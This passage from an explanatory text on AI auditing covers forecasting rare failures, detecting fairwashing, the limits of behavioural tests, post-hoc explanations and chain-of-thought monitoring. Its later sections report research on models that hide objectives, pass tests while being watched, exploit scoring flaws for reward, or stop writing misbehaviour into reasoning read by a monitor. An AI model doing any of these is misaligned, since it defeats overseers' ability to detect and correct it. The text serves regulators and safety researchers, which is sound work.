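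A precise rate of harmful answers for one prompt can be a poor guide to the rate for a reworded version. When Angell and colleagues had another chatbot reword requests, without trying to get round the safeguards, the chance of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. One model's estimated chance of answering a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives mathematically rigorous bounds on the chance of harmful output, but each bound applies to one fixed prompt and may not hold if the prompt is reworded.

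### Forecasting from near misses

Most auditors cannot run thirty million tests, so researchers have tried to get more information out of each one. A single refusal does not show whether the model had a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-billion chance of complying. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to forecast failures that no test has yet produced.

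Researchers can measure the chance that each test query brings out an unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten highest chances to larger numbers of queries. The method comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The researchers convert each query's chance, p, to a score, −log(−log p), and assume that among the riskiest queries the logarithm of the share scoring above a given level falls linearly as the level rises.

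An invented example shows what the straight line implies. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. Ten times as many queries halved the exponent. If the trend continues, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a 10⁻² chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 a 10⁻¹ chance, or one in ten. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly not have produced the behaviour, but it would have provided enough information to predict the much higher risk at 100,000.

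Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this on Anthropic's Claude models, mainly with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true chance. Across all their combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by a factor of a thousand or more. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a regulator.

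Most of these forecasts used the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because this can be calculated directly from the model's word probabilities. An auditor would need at least grey-box access to calculate it. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers instead, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

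The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues tested it only up to a thousandfold increase in scale and did not study attackers who adapt their requests to the model's answers. Their queries were also probably more alike than those of real users, because a single model wrote all the queries about a given substance from one kind of instruction.

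The forecast did worse in an independent test on real prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, to predict the highest chance that a reply to any one prompt would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast used 250 prompts to predict the worst of 2,050 and was about 60 times too low.

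Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that the riskiest scores continue along a straight line. The second is that the test set includes any rare kind of prompt that is much riskier than the rest. If it does not, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. The two researchers propose training the model itself so that its failures can be forecast accurately, which cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, so a regulator who received such a forecast would also want a measure that the developer had not used in training.

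Forecasting methods can do little about kinds of input that were never tested. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves a version of this for a model that misbehaves only in some hidden context. If the number of tests multiplied by the share of inputs in that context is around one or less, an auditor with black-box access cannot reliably estimate the risk, even if she chooses each question based on earlier answers. With 10,000 tests and a context that comes up once in 100,000 conversations, the product is 0.1, and she has less than a 10% chance of encountering the context. In the paper's setting, white-box access avoids this limit, but only if the model's activations contain a readable sign of the context. An auditor of a real system would first have to establish that they do.

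### When the company controls the interface

In the cases so far, the auditor has queried the system that the public uses. In many audits, however, the company sets up a separate interface for the auditor and knows that every query sent there is a test.

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023, revised March 2026) prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor who relies only on the company's query interface cannot detect "fairwashing", their word for showing the auditor a fair system and the public an unfair one. If no set of answers to the auditor's queries would satisfy the fairness rule, every company fails the audit, including the fair ones, and the audit is useless. If some set would, a company with an unfair system can supply those answers, and they can be identical to what a fair company would have sent. The auditor then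 knows that the interface complies with the rule, but she cannot learn anything about the system behind it by sending more queries through the same interface.

The lemma concerns only what the answers can prove, so informants, searches of the premises and laws against deceiving an auditor still matter. Researchers have found differences between what some platforms' official data interfaces returned and what their users saw, so the concern is practical as well as theoretical.

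Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose a second source of answers that the company does not control, such as the public website, which the auditor visits as an ordinary customer. The two sources need not match perfectly. A hiring tool's audit interface might have a field for gender, while the public form has only the applicant's name. The auditor can guess gender from first names, and on French names a simple rule based on the last letter is right 94.2% of the time. Wrong guesses will produce some mismatches even if the company is honest, so the auditor has to decide how many to tolerate.

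Suppose the bank approves 50% of men and 30% of women. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, below the 80% threshold that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues take from US hiring guidelines. To pass, if the audit interface's answers about men are genuine, its answers about women must show at least 40% approval, so at least 10 in every 100 of them must differ from the bank's real decisions.

The auditor now collects decision letters from 127 women and enters their details into the audit interface. Assume that her matching of letters to interface fields goes wrong 5.8% of the time, as in the example of the names. If the bank is honest, she should expect 127 × 0.058, or about 7, mismatches. If the bank has altered 10% of the answers, mismatches arise in two ways. An altered answer shows up when she matched the case correctly, and an unaltered answer looks wrong when she did not:

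127 × (0.10 × 0.942 + 0.90 × 0.058) ≈ 19

The binomial distribution gives the spread around each figure. If she accuses a bank of cheating at 13 or more mismatches, she will be wrong about an honest bank about 3% of the time and catch the dishonest one about 94% of the time.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested their method in a simulation on the UCI Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records. They trained a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and added first names to the records. The model gave women a positive result 24% as often as men. On the simulated audit interface, they then changed 32% of the women's negative results to positive, enough to push the ratio past 80%. With 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, the auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time. The formula would give nearly 100% if 32% of all the answers had changed, but women's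 negative results are only part of the data, which probably explains most of the difference. With about 340 cross-checks, detection reached 100%, but the estimate of how fair the interface's answers were became less precise.

The paper also gives regulators a formula for the number of cross-checks they need. That formula depends on a second one, for the smallest manipulation that a single-source auditor would miss. As printed, the second formula always gives a negative number at the 80% threshold. A regulator would do better to calculate the number of altered answers directly, as in the bank example.

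The auditor must get the error rate of her matching from a source other than the bank. If the bank persuaded her that matching fails 15% of the time, she would expect 19 mismatches from an honest bank, so finding 19 would not make her suspicious. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this requirement holds in general and compare it to the independence of financial auditors. The bank must also be unable to recognise her when she uses the public site.

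Even a clear alarm shows only that the two sources differ. The bank may have updated its model between the letters and the audit. A chatbot may answer the same prompt differently by chance, so an auditor would have to compare how often each kind of answer appears on the two interfaces. A company can also pass the test for mismatches and fail the test for fairness, or the reverse.

### Claims that a fault is absent

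An auditor can sometimes prove by querying that a system lacks a fault. If she knows that the credit model is a logistic regression with 30 numerical inputs, and it returns its exact probability of default, she can calculate every coefficient from 31 well-chosen queries. She can then check whether the coefficient for postcode is zero, although other inputs may still act as a stand-in for postcode. This works because she knows the model's form and can therefore work out its output for applicants she didn't ask about, but nobody has a comparable method for a chatbot.

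Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no number of queries can prove some claims about advanced models. Their example is the claim that a model has no hidden objective, a goal it pursues without revealing it. A model that has such an objective but behaves well whenever someone tests it leaves the same test record as a model that never had one, so the record cannot prove which of them the auditor has. The problem resembles the one with the bank's audit interface, except that here the model produces the misleading answers and the developer may be as deceived as the regulator.

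They divide claims according to the evidence that could support them:

| Claim | Do tests of behaviour suffice? | Does the claim need evidence from the model's internals? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias, or on errors under specified conditions | Yes | No |
| The model has a given capability | Yes | No |
| The model has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| The model does not deceive | No | Yes |

The table's first row overstates what tests can prove about bias. They suffice only if the inputs represent real use and the answers come from the real system, and a company that controls the audit interface can substitute other answers. The row on capability is more reliable, because one success is enough to show that a system has a capability. The table has no row for the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but elsewhere in the paper Seth and Sankarapu include limits on catastrophic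 capability among the things behavioural tests cannot verify.

Both authors work at Lexsi Labs, which according to CRN Asia's *Aurionpro unveils AurionAI* provides research and governance for an AI product that its parent company, Aurionpro, offers to banks. siliconindia's *Aurionpro's Arya.ai Unveils AryaXAI to Enhance AI Transparency and Safety* names Sankarapu as chief executive of another Aurionpro company, whose platform explains and audits models. Their employer could therefore gain if regulators asked for more evidence about models' internals, which is a reason to check their survey of laws carefully. They say that governments now require evidence that models have no hidden objectives, but they checked only four of the 21 laws and other instruments in their survey against the original text. One of those four, Article 55 of the EU AI Act, requires evaluation and adversarial testing,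 which they interpret as a demand for proof that something is absent.

Others have reached conclusions similar to the argument about identical records. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot determine which hidden properties a model has if the model may recognise that it is being tested.

Such results rule out proof. Regulators rarely have proof of anything, however, and it is a separate question whether a clean record should make them think a hidden objective less likely. Suppose, purely for illustration, that before any tests a regulator puts the probability of a hidden objective at 10%. A model without one always passes. What she should believe after a clean record depends on how likely a model *with* a hidden objective was to pass as well:

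| Chance that a model with a hidden objective passes every test | Probability of a hidden objective after a clean record |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 1.1% |

The middle row comes from Bayes' rule: (0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90). The top row, where concealment never fails, is the only one in which she learns nothing from the record. Seth and Sankarapu show that this row is possible, but not that real models belong there. A model that conceals its objective poorly would probably reveal it at some point in a long series of varied tests.

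Passing more tests lowers the probability that a model has a hidden objective, but only up to a point. If that probability starts at 10% and half of all models with hidden objectives would conceal them perfectly, it can never fall below 5.3%, however many tests the model passes. The regulator therefore needs to know how well models can conceal an objective, which can't be learned from the passed tests. Better evidence comes from measuring how often models recognise tests, and from experiments in which researchers plant a hidden objective and see whether auditors with access to the model's internals can find it.

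Seth and Sankarapu reply to the point about probability with a comparison to aviation and medical devices, where regulators accept statistical evidence. Engineers understand fairly well how an aircraft part fails, and physics limits the conditions it will meet. Frontier models have no such limits yet. This is a good reason to distrust a precise risk estimate, such as the 5.3% above, but a weaker reason to ignore the direction of the evidence.

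Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot scheme. A developer would support a claim about its model with three kinds of internal evidence, and an independent team would try to reproduce them in a secure computing environment. The first is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. The second identifies the internal components that produce the behaviour, and the third compares the model before and after safety training. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the scheme could replace one kind of weak assurance with another that merely looks more scientific, and they hope that agreement between the three will guard against this. The pilot accepts only claims that a verifier can check on a set of test cases, for example that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Even a successful pilot would therefore not show that a model has no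 hidden objective.

They also say that some results would change their minds, such as a record of ordinary behavioural tests routinely catching hidden objectives before release, or evidence that examining a model's internals is no better than good behavioural tests at distinguishing safe models from deceptive ones.

### Declaring the assumptions

Each conclusion in this section rests on premises that the test results cannot confirm. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish such premises, and their reasons for believing them, when they use evaluations to argue that a model is safe. Developers could withhold anything that would be dangerous to publish, and outside experts would review the premises and reasons.

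Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions behind tests of an existing model. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm. The test tasks must be good stand-ins for the dangerous ones, so that a model that fails the test could not do the dangerous task another way. And the evaluators must have drawn out the model's full abilities. They think a developer could perhaps justify all three assumptions for misuse by people, for instance by working with weapons experts and giving evaluators a version of the model without safety training. They see no current way to justify them for harm that a model might cause by acting on its own, because it might find routes that no human evaluator considered or underperform on purpose.

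Developers also test today's models to decide whether it is safe to train the next ones. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this practice, several of which concern warning signs. A developer may plan to stop when a model shows a lesser ability that the developer expects to appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the lesser ability does appear first, and if the gap between the two is long enough for someone to run the test and act on the result. They say no method exists for predicting the size of that gap, or whether there will be one.

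The proposal would make a statement such as "no harmful answers in 10,000 tests" much easier to judge. The developer would have to say how many of the prompts were truly different, where they came from and how often the grader misses a harmful answer. A claim about hidden objectives would need an estimate of how likely a model with such an objective would be to pass the same tests. A reviewer could often tell a good answer to these questions from a bad one. Companies might copy the same vague paragraphs from one report to the next, so the proposal's success would depend heavily on reviewers' willingness to reject them.

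Barnett and Thiergart argue that development of high-risk systems should stop unless reviewers judge the assumptions very likely to hold. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. They also say that developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions, so the rule would probably halt much work on the most advanced models. A regulator who did not want to go that far could still require developers to declare and justify their assumptions, and give less weight to any test result whose assumptions the developer could not defend.

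## Explanations of individual outputs

A regulator can send thousands of test applications to a bank's credit model, but a rejected applicant has only her own decision letter. If she asks for reasons, the bank will probably compute them with a post-hoc method, which is applied after the model has produced its output. Many chatbots offer another kind of explanation, the chain of thought, which is text the model writes before its answer and looks like a record of how it got there. Both kinds are easy to read but can mislead readers about what the model did.

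### LIME, counterfactuals and SHAP

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, explains a model's score for one applicant by approximating the model with a simpler one that is roughly right for similar applicants. It makes many copies of the application with small random changes, has the model score each copy, and fits a linear formula to the scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. A large coefficient for income means that income mattered to the model's scores for applications like this one. Somebody has to choose how far the copies may differ from the original, and a different choice can produce a different formula.

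A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an application that would have reversed the decision. Anyone who can query the model can check the explanation by entering the altered application. But there are usually many such changes. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 100 different counterfactuals for every applicant in German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 facts about each. A bank could truthfully tell a refused applicant that €4,000 more income would have been enough, without mentioning that a different postcode would also have been enough.

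SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides an applicant's score among the inputs. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings according to what each player adds. The players here are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. For any set S of inputs, the program fixes those inputs at the applicant's values, averages the model's output over the other inputs, and calls the result v(S). The weight of input j is the average change in v when j joins the set:

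φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out j, and n is the number of inputs. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

The formula leaves open how to average over the other inputs, and two methods are common. The interventional version draws their values from the whole population, regardless of the fixed inputs. The observational version draws them only from people who share the fixed values. If the fixed input is an age of 19, the interventional version also uses the incomes of 50-year-olds, while the observational version uses only those of other 19-year-olds.

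### A worked example

Suppose the bank's data has two fields, postcode and ethnicity, and the model uses only postcode. It predicts a 30% chance of default for postcode A and 10% for postcode B. Half of the applicants live in each, so the average prediction is 20%. Everyone in postcode A belongs to one ethnic group and everyone in postcode B to another. The bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 25%, including our applicant from postcode A.

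SHAP has to divide the 10 points between her 30% and the average of 20%. The two versions differ in one value:

| Inputs fixed at her values | v(S), interventional | v(S), observational |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Postcode | 30% | 30% |
| Ethnicity | 20% | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

When only ethnicity is fixed, the interventional version draws postcodes from the whole population and gets the average output. The observational version draws them from people of her ethnicity, who all live in postcode A. The two inputs can be fixed in either order, and the calculation averages over both orders, so each change counts for half.

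Interventional:
postcode = ½(30 − 20) + ½(30 − 20) = 10 points
ethnicity = ½(20 − 20) + ½(30 − 30) = 0 points

Observational:
postcode = ½(30 − 20) + ½(30 − 30) = 5 points
ethnicity = ½(30 − 20) + ½(30 − 30) = 5 points

Both answers are correct by their own definitions. The first is correct because the model ignores the ethnicity field, and the second because, among real applicants, ethnicity predicts the score as well as postcode does. A bank facing a discrimination claim would prefer to show the first, and the applicant's lawyer the second.

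The observational version also gives 5 and 5 for a model that uses only ethnicity, so a regulator could not tell from those figures which of the two models the bank was running. The interventional version distinguishes them, but its zero for ethnicity in the postcode model could suggest that the model treats both groups alike, when it refuses everyone in one group and approves everyone in the other.

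Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither version is better in general. They found that one worked better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery. Another option is to stop dividing the score between inputs that always move together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that weights for single inputs can fail even for very simple functions when inputs are correlated, and proposes weights for groups of inputs instead. In the example above, postcode and ethnicity as a group get 10 points under both versions. The group score removes the disagreement but no longer shows which field the model used.

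### When the bank chooses the explanation

Bordt et al. distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers looking for faults in their own model, from adversarial ones, where those giving and receiving the explanation want different things. A loan refusal is adversarial because the bank knows the applicant may use its explanation to challenge the decision.

Bordt and colleagues argue that in an adversarial setting the bank has too much freedom, because it chooses the explanation method and its settings. For methods such as SHAP, it also chooses the reference dataset, the people with whom the method compares the applicant. In a small constructed example with two population groups, switching between comparing a person with her own group and comparing her with everyone moved almost all the weight from one input to another.

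The bank chooses the model as well. On a dataset of diabetes patients, a linear model and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) made the same prediction for 94% of cases, but even when they agreed on a patient, SHAP could give quite different explanations. On German Credit, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. In each case the bank could defend its choice as reasonable, so an outsider would struggle to show that the bank had picked the explanation that suited it. Other researchers have shown that a dishonest provider can also manipulate the explanations themselves.

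In one of the paper's examples, the researchers trained a model to recognise breast cancer with 96% accuracy, then trained the same kind of model on randomly shuffled labels, which made it useless. For the patients they show, the SHAP explanations of the two models are hard to tell apart. A sensible-looking explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model works.

A regulator would need to query the model to check its explanations, and Bordt and colleagues argue that with this access she could instead test the decisions directly, on data of her own choosing. The postcode example supports their argument. An auditor can submit the applicant's form twice, changing only the ethnicity field, and see that the score stays at 30%. She can then compare the two groups' refusal rates and find that they are 100% and 0%. These tests separate the effect of changing the ethnicity field from the difference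 in refusal rates, which the two versions of SHAP mix together, and they do not require a choice of averaging method. The auditor still has to make sure that the interface she tests gives the same results as the system customers use.

The argument is weaker for the applicant, who usually cannot run tests. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge it is still unclear which legally relevant properties an examiner can assess through queries alone. Even so, a regulator's finding that the model refuses everyone in postcode A is more useful to the applicant's lawyer than a bar chart from the bank.

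### What an attribution can predict

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that a higher income would not necessarily reduce an applicant's risk, even if an explanation shows that her income added 10 points to it. An applicant who reads that explanation will probably assume that it would.

SHAP's weights must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, a property called completeness. If income is the only input, it gets the whole difference. Two models could both give her a 30% risk, against an average of 20%. In the first, risk falls steadily as income rises, while in the second it falls overall but rises for a stretch around her income. Income has a weight of 10 percentage points in both models, but another €1,000 a year would lower her risk under the first and raise it under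 the second.

The theorem extends this to many inputs and covers every method that has both completeness and linearity. Linearity means that when inputs do not interact, each gets the weight it would have had alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, have both properties. If the model comes from a flexible enough family, as most neural networks do, then any weight for an input is compatible with any behaviour near the applicant. Someone who sees only the weight may do no better than chance at predicting whether a higher value would raise or lower the score. An input with a weight of zero may still affect the score.

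This worst-case result proves that misleading models exist, but a bank may never train one. It also does not apply to linear models, for which these methods recover the true effect of each input. To test normally trained models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (including credit approvals) and three of images. They asked whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output responded to that input at all. They found the true answers by changing the input slightly and running the network again.

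SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. These experiments covered only neural networks, so they are weaker evidence about the tree-based models that are also common in lending.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then querying the model many times to answer it. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a 5% change in ten inputs can move a model's output by more than 1%. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, then with about 20,000 queries she would find the effect over 90% of the time when it exists and would never report it when it doesn't. Running that many queries on a credit model takes little computation.

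SHAP shows only how the facts about an applicant moved her score away from the average. That may be a fair way to describe a decision, but it is a mistake to read it as advice about what to change. A counterfactual is safer for that purpose because it has been tested by running the altered application through the model.

### Disagreement between methods

Data scientists run into these problems in their daily work. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal for which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

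Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One was COMPAS, which records seven facts about each criminal defendant and a score for their risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has more inputs, and at least as strong for neural networks as for a simple logistic regression. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs that people had already divided into regions, with a rank correlation of about 0.9.

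In a separate online study, the researchers showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In a third of cases, participants preferred one method for general reasons, such as its theory or how recently it was published. In about another third, they picked the explanation that fitted their intuition. The paper also reports that in 86% of responses, participants either used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve disagreements in their daily work or did not know how to resolve them, though this figure appears to be based on only 14 people.

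*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects that many of these comparisons are unfair. Some methods measure how the output changes near the applicant, while SHAP measures the difference from an average, so they should not be expected to agree. The paper argues that disagreement is informative only when the methods use the same comparison group and the same definition of a missing input. This is a good reason not to treat every conflict as an error. Bordt and colleagues had anticipated the objection and replied that it supports their point, because a bank can choose which quantity to report. An applicant who receives one bar chart will not know what the other methods would have shown.

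Even with an agreed explanation method, the bank would still choose the model, and that choice can change the explanation. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) used SHAP throughout and made 93,510 comparisons between models with the same predictions, across 24 datasets. In more than a third of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' explanations was below 0.5. Explanations mostly agreed between models of the same type but often differed between tree-based and linear models. For one defendant whom both types rated high-risk, SHAP gave prior convictions as the main reason for one model's rating and age for the other's.

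This preprint has a single author. The models agreed on yes-or-no predictions but could have reached them in different ways, so each explanation may have accurately described its own model. That makes the result weaker evidence against SHAP than it might appear. It is still a problem for the defendant, because the official reason depended on a technical choice that made no difference to the outcome.

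Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make a more general claim in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be, beyond what the decision already shows. More precisely, the functions that match both the decision and the explanation must form a less complex set than those that match the decision alone. They prove that, by this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general and counterfactuals are uninformative for smooth functions in general. SHAP becomes informative if the trees are shallow, and counterfactuals become informative if there is a limit on how fast the function can change.

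Two of the five authors also wrote the Bordt paper, so this confirmation is not fully independent. The standard is also strict, because it concerns what the recipient learns about the whole model. A counterfactual that fails it still gives an applicant one true and useful fact, that the bank would have approved her with €4,000 more income.

Günther and colleagues suggest a remedy that would be useful under either standard. A bank could state how simple or stable its model is, or confirm that an explanation holds for this applicant and everyone with similar figures. An auditor could check such a statement by testing. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that, without such a statement, current methods would satisfy Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation.

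### Where explanations help

The same methods are less controversial when an engineer uses them on her own model. If LIME suggests that a model for reading X-rays relies on a watermark in the corner, the engineer can remove the watermark and see whether the prediction changes. If the lead is false, she loses an afternoon, and she has no reason to choose the explanation that makes the model look best. Bordt and colleagues accept this use, as well as use in scientific exploration.

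Explanations of loan refusals also help lenders meet some legal duties. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it is not enough to tell her only that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation has long required the reasons to describe factors the lender actually scored. That favours the interventional version of SHAP, and in the example above the letter would have to name the postcode. The commentary has also allowed lenders to choose the main reasons in more than one way, including by comparing the applicant with the average applicant or with applicants who only just passed. So the law allows some of the ambiguity that worries Bordt and colleagues, but the applicant can still use the reasons, for example to have her record corrected if the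 letter names a debt she has already repaid.

The EU's data protection law also gives people some rights to information about automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that a complex formula would not sufficiently explain the decision, but that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might. Such an explanation is close to a counterfactual. The ruling makes counterfactuals more useful in law, but it does not specify which one a company should give when many are possible.

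A lender can avoid much of the problem by using a model that people can read, such as a short scorecard that adds and subtracts points. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use such models because explanations of complicated ones are too often wrong. The loss of accuracy may be small. In Bordt and colleagues' tests on German Credit, logistic regression was right 74% of the time and a more complicated tree-based model 76%, although a dataset of 1,000 applicants is too small to be conclusive. A readable model can still discriminate, for example through a one-line rule about postcodes, but a regulator can see the rule. Bordt and colleagues expected such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this where interests conflict.

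A chatbot cannot be written as a scorecard, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues for building interpretability into a language model during training. It argues that standard training rewards only good predictions and creates no readable variables that the predictions must depend on. Searching for such variables after training can succeed, but success is not guaranteed.

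### Chains of thought

Most people who want to know why a chatbot gave an answer will look at its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers now train many models to write long chains of thought, which improves their results on difficult problems. The text is often clear, and sometimes it contains an explicit plan to cheat on a test. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

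In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers concluded that the hint had influenced it and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Both reasoning models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, mentioned it in well under half of these cases. In another experiment, a model learned to earn reward through a flaw in the scoring of its training tasks, and its reasoning rarely mentioned the flaw.

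These results show that a chain of thought can leave out something that changed the answer. They are weaker evidence about complicated misconduct, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out in writing. Later in 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several organisations, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, made this distinction in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that on hard enough tasks, current models have to use the written text as working memory, so parts of a long and difficult plan should appear there. For example, an agent that needs twenty steps to get round a company's access controls would probably have to write some of them down.

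The paper's subtitle calls this opportunity "new and fragile". Training that rewards only correct results could gradually make the reasoning less readable, and new designs might let models do more of their reasoning without text. Developers can also undermine monitoring directly, since a model trained against a monitor that reads its reasoning may learn to misbehave without writing about it. The researchers asked developers to measure how well monitoring works for each model, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

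*Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict from a system's written reasoning whether the system did or will do a particular thing. This is more practical than asking whether the reasoning is a complete account, because a regulator may need to know only whether an agent cheated. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. The training that OpenAI examined had not caused a large decline in monitorability.

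That finding did not hold for every later model. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship. A regulator should therefore not rely on a detection rate measured on an earlier model, even one from the same developer.

### Reading a trace

When a chain of thought shows misconduct, such as a plan to delete a log file, a regulator has good reason to investigate. The text alone does not prove that the system carried out the plan, because a model may consider an action and then reject it. The regulator should compare the chain of thought with the record of what the system did. If the log file is gone, the chain of thought is also evidence that the deletion was deliberate, which the record of actions might not show.

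A trace with no sign of misconduct is much weaker evidence, and its value depends on how often misconduct would have shown up. Suppose an agent cheats on 10% of tasks and monitors never raise false alarms. If traces reveal 80% of the cheating, a clean trace reduces the chance that the agent cheated on a given task from 10% to about 2%. If they reveal only 25%, the chance is still almost 8%.

Usually only the developer can measure this rate, and it has to do so on the model in use and for the kind of misconduct in question. A high rate for cheating on programming tasks does not show that the reasoning would reveal a bias against some users, because a model may not need written steps to act on that bias. The regulator also needs to know whether the developer trained the model against a monitor of its reasoning, and whether she is reading the original text. Some companies show users only a summary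 written by another model, and that summary may leave out a sentence about deleting a log file.

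## Test audits of models with planted faults

Researchers measure how often audits find faults by running what they call auditing games. One group trains a fault into a model, and another group, or an AI agent, searches for it without knowing what it is. The researchers then count the successful searches. They can run the same search with and without access to the model's internals, so the games are also the most direct test so far of whether that access helps.

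### One model and four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known test audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The model's hidden objective was to do whatever it believed would earn high scores, so it tended to put chocolate in recipes whether or not it belonged. The researchers then trained the model not to reveal this objective.

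Three of the four teams found the planted fault. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to the samples of training data.

Some of the winners also used a sparse autoencoder. A language model spreads each idea over thousands of activations, and each activation helps represent many ideas, so the raw numbers are hard for a person to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts them into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. The auditor gets a list of labels, such as "flattery", for each word the model reads or writes. She then has to work out whether, for example, the "flattery" feature is active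 because the model is flattering the user or because the user asked what flattery means.

Four teams are too few to show how much interpretability was needed. The losing team had neither the weights nor the training data, so it is unclear which it needed more. A team that found a suggestive feature could also search the training data for documents that explained it, which an auditor with only the weights could not do.

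Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers replaced them with an AI agent that had tools for chat, interpretability and searching the training data. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Agents often fixed on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The interpretability and data-search tools were both key to finding the objective. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so the rates may overstate the agent's ability, and they come from one model with one fault.

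### AuditBench

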